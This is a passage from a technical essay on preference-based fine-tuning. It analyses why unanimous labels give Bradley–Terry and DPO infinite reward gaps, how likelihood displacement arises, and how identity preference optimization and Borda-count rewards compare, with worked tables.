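| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 | 429 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 | 269 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.18 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.69 | 21 |

The formula correctly predicts the rise and fall of the gap, but not its size. Above 2g, the measured averages are between 28% and 59% of the predicted gap. This is unsurprising because the formula describes one training pair, while the averages cover held-out pairs, some of which the model ranks wrongly. The policy also moved noticeably at β = 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement. Because g comes from the same sweep, the agreement in shape is only a consistency check.

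The reward gap rises with β throughout the table, but a large gap in DPO need not mean a large change in behaviour. The run with the largest gap barely changed the policy, and the run that changed it most had a mean reward gap of only 0.38.

One cannot distinguish these cases by their loss, which depends only on the product βh. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, another preference data set, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the step size. From the first epoch on, their average validation losses differed by at most about 0.005. After six epochs, the KL divergence was 0.81 per token for the first model and 0.28 for the second.

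Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β, so that β no longer changes the step size at the start of training. The stalling gap then falls steadily as β rises. Dividing by β changes the speed of training but not the optimum, so a unanimous pair still has no finite best gap. For the values of β usual for DPO, between about 0.01 and 0.2, Adam already cancels β's effect on the step size, so the rise and fall in the table mainly matters for plain gradient descent or extremely small β.

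### Stopping early

Stopping training earlier gives smaller gaps, and held-out data can help choose when to stop. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of held-out pairs as the raters did and gives every pair a gap of the same size. The held-out loss is lowest when that size is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The loss is then 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts even odds. If training continues until the gaps reach 6.9 without changing the rankings, the loss rises to 1.73.

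The misranked pairs act like the dissenting labels that the training data lacked, so stopping training at the lowest held-out loss gives the reward scale some basis in people's choices. But the same scale applies to the whole model, so stopping early shrinks the gap for lethal advice as well as the gap for typos.

Training for a single epoch has a similar effect, because each comparison gets only one chance to widen its own gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons together, a single pass was enough to overfit the reward model, since each response could appear in several separate updates. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together improved both validation accuracy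 and validation loss. According to a footnote, the model tends to overfit after a single epoch.

Growing gaps cannot fully explain this overfitting, because scaling every gap equally leaves accuracy unchanged. The network was probably also memorising particular responses. Still, one labeler's ranking contains no contradictions, so only the short training and the features shared with other prompts limited the gaps within a prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the developers shifted the rewards so that labelers' example answers scored zero on average, which left every gap unchanged.

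Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can stop the growth. In the single-pair model, decay of strength α balances the push from the labels when 1/(1 + e^Δ) = αΔ. The gap settles at 3.4 for α = 0.01, 5.2 for 0.001 and 7.2 for 0.0001. Like explicit penalties on the reward, and unlike early stopping, weight decay gives a true finite optimum. But it acts slowly. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, which are plausible settings for fine-tuning, 1,000 steps of decay would shrink a weight by only about 0.1%. In a run that short, the size of the gap depends far more on when training ends than on the decay.

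## How direct preference optimization inherits the infinite gap

DPO fits a policy to the same preference pairs as a reward model, using the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. Unanimous labels therefore also push DPO towards an infinite reward gap, and in DPO that gap directly changes how often the language model gives each answer.

### From a reward to a policy and back

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual RLHF objective. For one prompt and a known reward r, the policy should maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Define a new distribution over responses,

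π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

The optimal policy thus multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is their reward gap. If nine out of ten labels favor one response, the gap is 2.20, which multiplies that response's odds by 9 when β is 1, by 1.25 when β is 10, and by about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1.

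Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z,

and the last term is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels:

Δ = β[log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π\*(y′)/π_ref(y′))] = βh.

DPO replaces π\* with the policy being trained, π, and minimises −Σ log σ(βh) over the recorded pairs, where h is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the chosen response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), serves as the reward model.

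This change of variables still allows every finite reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. So if no finite reward function maximises the likelihood of the labels, no policy that gives every response a positive probability maximises it either.

For each pair, the DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight βσ(−βh). The weight is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

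### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues criticise DPO because the strength of its KL penalty doesn't affect the optimal policy when preferences are unanimous. If people always prefer y to y′, the reward gap is infinite, so the optimal policy gives y′ a probability of zero however large the penalty strength β is.

The table shows the optimal policy for two responses that the reference policy makes equally likely. The winner's probability is then σ(Δ/β).

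| True probability p of preferring the winner | Reward gap Δ | Winner's probability, β = 1 | Winner's probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 0.80 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces people's choice probabilities. With β = 10, it stays much closer to the reference, and the loser keeps a fifth of the probability even when only one person in a million would choose it. Azar and colleagues say that the penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. The table supports this but shows that the weakening is gradual. For any p below 1, a large enough β can still keep the policy near the reference.

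"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to the logarithm of the odds that a response is preferred, which direct preference optimization maximises on average. Raising a response's probability of being preferred from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to its reward, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, though the second change would mean that far more people prefer the response.

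A unanimous sample has the same effect even when the true preference is mild. If people prefer y with probability 0.8 and β is 10, the correct policy gives y a probability of 0.53, but the DPO optimum gives it a probability of 1 whenever all the labels favour y. If the pair has only one label and it favours y′, the optimum gives y a probability of 0, even though most people prefer y.

A probability of zero may be harmless for the misspelt answer in the typo example, since the model can give the correct version instead. It does more harm when the losing response was nearly as good, or when it lost only because one rater clicked carelessly.

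### Azar and colleagues' experiments

Azar and colleagues tested DPO on a problem with three possible responses and no prompt. Their data set D1 contains three comparisons, in which a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The policy has one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps, using a step size of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

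DPO put essentially all the probability on a for every β tested, and the results hardly varied between seeds. Identity preference optimization (IPO), the paper's alternative, kept the policy closer to the reference when the penalty was strong. Ford's condition predicts the DPO result, because a never lost. A single extra comparison in which c beats a would have made all the gaps finite.

The experiment shows the limit that DPO approaches, but a shorter run or a much larger β could leave it well short of that limit. The penalty loses its effect only in the limit. If training stopped at a reward gap of 18.4, the winner of two responses that started out equally likely would have a probability of 0.99999999 at β = 1 but only 0.86 at β = 10.

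Two further examples in the same paper do not support its conclusions as printed. In the data set D3, a beats b once, b beats a once, and c is never compared. Azar and colleagues use D3 to argue that DPO removes a response that never wins. But the loss on this data set is −log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh), which is lowest at h = 0, so the optimal gap between a and b is finite. The loss does not depend on c, and the gradient is zero when training starts from the reference policy. The claim does hold for a response that has lost at least once and never won.

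The other example has four responses, with these probabilities that the row response beats the column response:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

According to the paper, DPO picks y1 because y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99, while IPO picks y4, which beats every other response. However, if all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards make each response's expected number of wins match the actual number, so they rank the responses by row sum. That puts y4 first, about 0.85 ahead of y1. Averaging each response's log-odds of winning also puts y4 first. DPO could still pick y1 if some pairs were much more common than others, but the table alone gives no reason to expect it.

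These errors leave the main criticism intact, since D1 and the two-response calculation are enough to establish it.

### Does a separate reward model help?

Standard RLHF uses the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because developers underfit the reward model. Regularization keeps the rewards finite even for unanimous pairs, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy in the reinforcement learning stage. In their view, DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

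An appendix to their own paper helps test this explanation. It proves that if the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimiser, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A separate reward model therefore offers no protection when both methods reach their optimum. When no finite minimiser exists, the resulting policies depend on where each method stops.

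Suppose a developer stops training a reward model when the gap for a unanimous pair is 5, then finds the best policy for that reward with β = 1. The policy multiplies the reference odds by e^5, or about 148. A DPO run that stops at h = 5 does the same. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 5 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 50, and a DPO run that stops at a log-ratio gap of 50 produces the same odds.

A separate reward model makes it easier to control the stopping point. The developer can regularise it and check it on held-out pairs before training the language model, and can reuse it with a different β. In DPO, the settings that limit the reward gap also determine how well the policy learns everything else. This supports Azar and colleagues' explanation of what happens in practice, but a developer could also underfit a DPO policy on purpose.

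For RLHF and DPO to share an optimum, the policy must also be flexible enough to reach it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy and a restricted set of policies. The reward model can represent the true reward exactly. As β shrinks, RLHF moves nearly all the probability away from the worst response, but DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β.

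With limited data, the two methods can differ even without such a restriction. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares them when the reward is linear in d_R features and the log-probabilities of the optimal policy are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. With n comparisons, RLHF's shortfall from its objective is of order √(d_R/n) and DPO's is of order d_P/(βn), ignoring logarithmic factors. RLHF can therefore do better when the reward is simple but the corresponding policy is complicated, and a smaller β increases DPO's error.

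*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response.

Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected response by 100 to 1, while people prefer the other response with probability 0.8. With β = 1, RLHF multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 4, so its optimal policy still favours the rejected response by 25 to 1. DPO has the same optimum if 80% of the labels favour the preferred response and 20% favour the rejected one. The substitution in its derivation is an algebraic identity, which holds whichever response the policy makes more likely.

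DPO and RLHF differ when every label favours the same response, because DPO then keeps raising the odds of that response without limit. Yang and colleagues' proof compares a DPO loss on such labels with RLHF under a finite true reward. The difference they find therefore comes mostly from the infinite reward gap, rather than from a hidden assumption in the derivation.

A policy can have a low DPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In this example, the loss starts at 0.69 and has already fallen to 0.01 when the policy reaches even odds. Until then the rejected response is more likely, although the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly from the first step. The gradient becomes so small as the loss falls that training may end before the preferred response becomes the more likely one.

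### Where the probability goes

In the examples with two responses, any probability the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one. A language model can produce an enormous number of other responses, so the probability can go to those instead. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can decrease while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

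The table shows two policies for a prompt with one recorded pair. Both have a log-ratio gap of 9.21 and, at β = 0.1, a loss of 0.34.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.00005 | about 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.9999 |

Policy A is what a developer would hope for. Policy B has made the chosen response a hundred times less likely, yet both policies have the same loss. As in the earlier sports example, nobody has compared the other responses with either member of the pair, so the data don't determine their rewards relative to the pair's.

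*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Proposition 1 states that, at any global optimum and for any β, the log-ratio gap of every pair is infinite. By Corollary 1, the total probability of all responses that were never rejected must approach 1 at these optima, and each chosen response must keep a probability above zero. The chosen responses' probabilities can be small, however, so nearly all the probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the training data.

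Fisch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are closer to real training than they seem, since preference data often have one label per pair and policies have billions of parameters. However, real policies share parameters between responses, which can limit the drift or push it in an unhelpful direction. Fisch and colleagues also note that β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but not the solution itself. To avoid this problem, they propose fitting the policy to the finite gaps of a separate reward model.

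Even the balanced data set D3 doesn't determine the probability of the unseen response c. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two comparisons to show that DPO can have infinitely many optima. With a uniform reference, a policy that gives a and b half the probability each has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that puts nearly all the probability on c and splits the rest equally between a and b. The finite gap between a and b doesn't determine their total probability.

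The KL penalty in the original RLHF objective would settle this, because the penalty covers every response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO loses this coverage, since a penalty that covers only the responses in the data set leads to exactly the same DPO loss.

The altered problem has a different solution. Let r_max be the highest reward of any unseen response. Since unseen responses carry no penalty, the policy moves probability to the best of them until the marginal value of each seen response is also r_max. This gives

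π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^((r(y) − r_max)/β − 1).

The difference between two seen responses is still Δ/β, so the loss is unchanged. But if some unseen response is at least as good as y, then y's probability falls to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. This holds for both chosen and rejected responses, even when the reward gap is finite. The loss allows this drop, but training won't necessarily produce it.

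### A model that repeats one word

Whether training produces the fall depends on which responses share parameters. Fisch and colleagues work this out for a bag-of-words model, a policy that draws each word independently and ignores word order. In this model, DPO changes each word's score in proportion to how many more times the word appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one.

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 equally likely words and each response is three words long. The chosen response is "the government said" and the rejected one is "the goverment said". Training raises the score of "government", lowers that of "goverment" and leaves every other score unchanged. The table shows what happens as the log-ratio gap grows.

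| Log-ratio gap h | "the government said" | "the goverment said" | "government government government" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 12.4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.04 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.88 |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.999 |

At first the chosen response becomes more likely, because it contains the favoured word, "government". Its probability peaks at a gap of about 12.4. After that, "government" takes so much probability from "the" and "said" that the whole response becomes less likely. At a gap of about 20.6, the response's probability returns to its initial value. If the label is unanimous, the gap keeps growing and this probability goes to zero.

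Fisch and colleagues prove that if the two responses differ in the counts of more than one word, each gradient step lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. The probability itself can still rise for a while, as it does here. They also show that training moves the model towards responses that repeat whichever word has the largest difference in counts, and that the chosen response loses more probability when the two responses are similar. Choosing when to stop training is therefore a compromise between similar pairs, which degrade quickly, and dissimilar ones, which need more training.

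Unanimous labels make the fall in the chosen response's likelihood unlimited, but a modest reward gap can also cause a fall if β is small. If nine labels out of ten favour the correct spelling and β is 0.1, the optimal log-ratio gap is 22, which is past the point where the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start. With β = 1, the optimal gap is 2.2, and the response ends up more likely.

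A real language model uses context, so it can learn to spell a word correctly without repeating it. The bag-of-words model mainly shows that a preference between two responses can be a poor guide to how a model should treat other responses.

### Falling likelihoods in language models

Several groups, including Pal and colleagues (2024), had noticed that real models also make the chosen response less likely during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

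Researchers had previously attributed this to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between many training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model to give the preferred answer. The table gives the starting probability of the preferred token and its lowest level during training, averaged over ten runs.

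| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
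| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the preferred answer, such as "yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. When they had similar meanings, the probability often went to an answer with the opposite meaning.

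This happens because a language model scores each token by multiplying a context vector by a fixed vector for that token. Training can therefore raise one token above another by moving the context vector in the direction of the difference between their vectors. For example, suppose the space has a single dimension for how affirmative an answer is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the context vector in the positive direction. A move of one unit lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but the model now answers "Yes".

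For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score. They add up the model's internal vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. In their experiments, pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Two answers that differ by one letter, as in the typo example, are likely to have similar internal vectors. An easily labeled, low-stakes pair can therefore have an infinite gap with large side effects.

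The effect can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the preference pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop.

A different process can concentrate the lost probability on answers the model already favoured. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises work by Ren and Sutherland on this "squeezing effect", in which the push against rejected responses dominates the DPO gradient. When a gradient step applied directly to the token scores lowers one token's log-probability, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last one is rejected. A step of size 1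 changes the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002, so the second and third tokens lose probability even though they were not rejected.

The push against the rejected response is also the only one that can continue forever. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the chosen response's log-ratio can never rise above −log π_ref(y). An infinite gap therefore requires the rejected response's probability to go to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the logarithm amplifies changes in the rejected response's probability as that probability shrinks. Halving it widens the gap by 0.69, whether it starts at 0.5 or at one in a million.

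### Is some fall expected?

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the chosen responses should become less likely. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy, the implicit reward is

E[β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended in the original paper when no suitable fine-tuned model is available. The chosen responses then resemble draws from the reference policy, so their average implicit reward should fall too.

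An experiment that trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts fits this account. When the model was fine-tuned before direct preference optimization, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them grew. When it wasn't fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

A fall in the average log-ratio can be harmless. Suppose the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over ten good answers, and DPO raises one answer's probability to 0.91 and lowers each of the others to 0.01. The average log-ratio is then −1.85, though every answer is still good. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) report in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a slightly lower likelihood tends to make outputs more diverse and helps a model to generalise. Rafailov, Chittepu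 and colleagues found in their summarisation experiments that win rates improved as the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, then declined as it fell further.

But the identity gives only the average fall for a given distance from the reference policy. It doesn't show where the probability went, and would hold even if the policy had moved to nonsense. It also applies to responses sampled from the reference policy, so it predicts a fall for the recorded responses only to the extent that initial fine-tuning has made the reference policy match their distribution. In Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments, the preferred token also lost probability in models that had skipped this step, so fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. *From r to Q* itself acknowledges that DPO will favour extrapolated responses over all the recorded data, which could cause overfitting.

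The fall matters more when a prompt has few good responses. A request for a poem has many, so losing the recorded one may do little harm. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies, including Pal and colleagues', in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

The chosen response can still become less likely when the gap has a finite target. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement in their one-token experiments when they replaced DPO with IPO, which also constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios.

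## Identity preference optimization

A unanimous preference makes the Bradley–Terry reward gap infinite because the gap is the logarithm of the odds, and odds have no upper limit. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a general objective that also covers DPO and standard RLHF.

### Log-odds or probabilities

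For a single prompt, let p(y over y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the alternatives y′, which in practice is often the language model that wrote the responses in the data set. The policy should maximise

E[Ψ(p(y over y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. This is the RLHF objective with the reward

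g(y) = E[Ψ(p(y over y′))], averaged over y′ from μ.

The best policy is therefore π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. The log-ratio gap between two responses is their difference in g divided by β.

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(p(y over y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is the ordinary reward minus a constant, and the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. But Ψ goes to infinity as q approaches 1, so g(y) is infinite if everyone prefers y to even one response that μ can produce.

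IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function. The reward g(y) is then the win rate of y, the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to Ψ, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.91 adds 0.41. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes IPO as ordinary RLHF with this win rate as the reward.

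Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason why the reward can overwhelm the KL penalty in DPO but not in IPO. However, this protection weakens as β shrinks, because the best policy can multiply the reference odds between two responses by up to e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

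IPO also does not require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. In Azar and colleagues' example with four responses, three of which form a preference cycle, the win rates are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO gives the last response a probability of 0.78.

### From win rates to a loss

A developer could estimate every win rate and then use reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues derive a loss that needs only recorded choices. Write h(y, y′) for the log-ratio gap between two responses. The best policy satisfies h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/β for every pair, so it minimises

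E[(h(y, y′) − (g(y) − g(y′))/β)²],

where y and y′ both come from μ, independently of each other.

A single label does not reveal a win rate. It shows only whether y beat y′, which one can write as I = 1 if it did and I = 0 if it did not. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the difference in win rates with I leaves the best policy unchanged. The loss becomes

E[(h(y, y′) − I/β)²].

This works even though I has the wrong average for an individual pair. If two responses have equal win rates and split their labels evenly, the difference in win rates is 0, but I averages 1/2. The errors cancel because each pair is equally likely to come up in either order.

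To see this, let h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′), where a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Both losses contain the same h² term, so they can differ only in the term that multiplies h by the target. Responses from μ win half their comparisons with each other on average, so the average of g is 1/2, and both E[h · (g(y) − g(y′))] and E[h · I] reduce to E[a(y)(2g(y) − 1)].

Each recorded choice then counts twice, once with the winner first (I = 1) and once with the loser first (I = 0). If h is the log-ratio gap of the chosen response over the rejected one, the average of the two terms is

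½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss is the sum of (h − 1/(2β))² over the recorded choices. Each label pulls the log-ratio gap h towards 1/(2β), halfway between 0 and 1/β. The target for the reward gap Δ = βh is therefore 1/2 for any β. Once Δ exceeds 1/2, the IPO loss pulls it back down, whereas the DPO loss would keep pushing it up.

Papers scale the target differently. Fisch and colleagues treat IPO as a special case of their method in which the chosen response has reward 1 and the rejected one has reward 0, so the target for h is 1/β. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty by 1/β instead of β, so a larger β weakens the penalty and the target is β/2. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 in the notation used here, 10 in Fisch and colleagues' and 0.05 in Chen, He and colleagues'.

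### A single pair

If a share p of the labels on an isolated pair favours y, the squared errors balance at

Δ = p − 1/2.

| Labels for y | Bradley–Terry gap | IPO gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 0.50 |

One accidental click among ten labels now lowers the gap only from 0.50 to 0.40.

When the labels are unanimous and the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, the winner's probability is σ(1/(2β)).

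| β | Winner's probability, IPO | Winner's probability, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 |

With IPO, the penalty is effective again, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference. Hu and colleagues prove that this always holds for IPO, while it can fail for DPO when each pair has only one label.

The same value of β has different effects in IPO and DPO. For nearly even preferences, the log-odds are about 4(p − 1/2), so IPO with β = 0.25 behaves much like DPO with β = 1. At p = 0.6 both give a log-ratio gap of about 0.4, and at p = 0.8 the gaps are 1.2 for IPO and 1.39 for DPO. The difference grows as preferences approach unanimity. At p = 0.99 the gaps are 1.96 for IPO and 4.60 for DPO, and at p = 1 they are 2 and infinite.

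IPO also handles small samples better. If 80% of people prefer y, the correct IPO gap is 0.3. A single label gives a gap of 0.5 four times out of five and −0.5 the rest of the time, which averages 0.3. A policy that treats many similar pairs alike can therefore average out the errors. But IPO ignores the amount of evidence for a preference, since one label and a hundred unanimous labels both give a gap of 0.5.

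*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that a uniform target of 1/2 makes the fitted gap too large for pairs whose true reward gap is smaller and too small for pairs whose true gap is larger. The objection about smaller gaps holds for a pair with one label but not for a pair with many, because the labels on a close pair contradict each other. If the true Bradley–Terry gap is 0.4, about 60% of people prefer the better response, and with many labels IPO fits a gap of only 0.1.

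Identity preference optimization gives an isolated pair with unanimous labels a gap of 0.5, whether the losing response contains a typo or could kill someone. Fisch and colleagues' method can give these two cases different targets because it takes them from a separate reward model. But if that model was trained only on the same unanimous labels, its gaps depend on when training stopped.

Hu and colleagues also object that IPO and DPO both push the policy away from the reference even for prompts where the reference is already ideal. Suppose 80% of people prefer y and the reference policy gives y a probability of 0.8. With β = 1, IPO raises this to 0.84 and DPO raises it to 0.94. This is a fault if the policy should reproduce people's choice probabilities, as Hu and colleagues would like. The RLHF objective instead rewards the policy for giving the popular answer more often than people choose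 it.

### Three ranked responses

In Azar and colleagues' data set D1, a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. With β = 1, the IPO target for each pair is a gap of 0.5. The three targets can't all be met, because if a were 0.5 above b and b were 0.5 above c, a would be 1 above c. The best compromise puts a 1/3 above b and b 1/3 above c, so a is 2/3 above c. With a uniform reference policy, the scores of a, b and c are 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and their probabilities are proportional to 1.40, 1 and 0.72.

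| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, β = 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| DPO, any β | 1 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, if people all agree on a strict order of n responses and compare every pair equally often, adjacent responses have a reward gap of 1/n, and the best and worst have a gap of (n − 1)/n. The corresponding log-ratio gaps are 1/(nβ) and (n − 1)/(nβ).

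### IPO as a Borda count

These rewards amount to a Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every candidate ranked below it. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) prove that if every rater ranks all the responses and the data cover all pairs evenly, the best IPO policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(ηB(y)). Here B(y) is the total Borda score, and η is 1 divided by the product of β, the number of responses and the number of raters.

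A Borda count can separate trivial preferences from serious ones to some extent. Suppose raters rank ten answers to a medical question, placing the best answer first, the same answer with a typo second, and a dangerous answer last. The answer with the typo then gets a reward 0.1 lower than the best answer, and the dangerous answer gets a reward 0.9 lower. If raters had compared only the best answer and one of these flawed answers, the gap would have been 0.5 in either case.

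However, the reward gap between two responses depends on how many alternatives rank between them, which may not reflect how much worse one is than the other. Suppose instead that nine of the ten answers are sound but have different numbers of typos, from zero to eight, and the tenth is dangerous. Everyone prefers fewer typos and ranks the dangerous answer last. The reward gap is then 0.8 between the answers with zero and eight typos, but only 0.1 between the answer with eight typos and the dangerous one.

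*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which this leads to a worse choice. Strategy C has the highest total utility across several queries but never comes first. Strategy A gets a Borda score of 4 and C gets 3, so A is chosen. This can happen if A wins narrowly on most queries and fails badly on another, because the ranks do not record the size of the failure.

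*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the ratio of the highest available average utility to the Borda winner's average utility. It assumes that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a factor that sets how sharply they affect choices. The bound is 1.17 when this factor is 1 and 25 when it is 10. The bound grows without limit as choices become deterministic, so the guarantee is weakest where preferences are unanimous.

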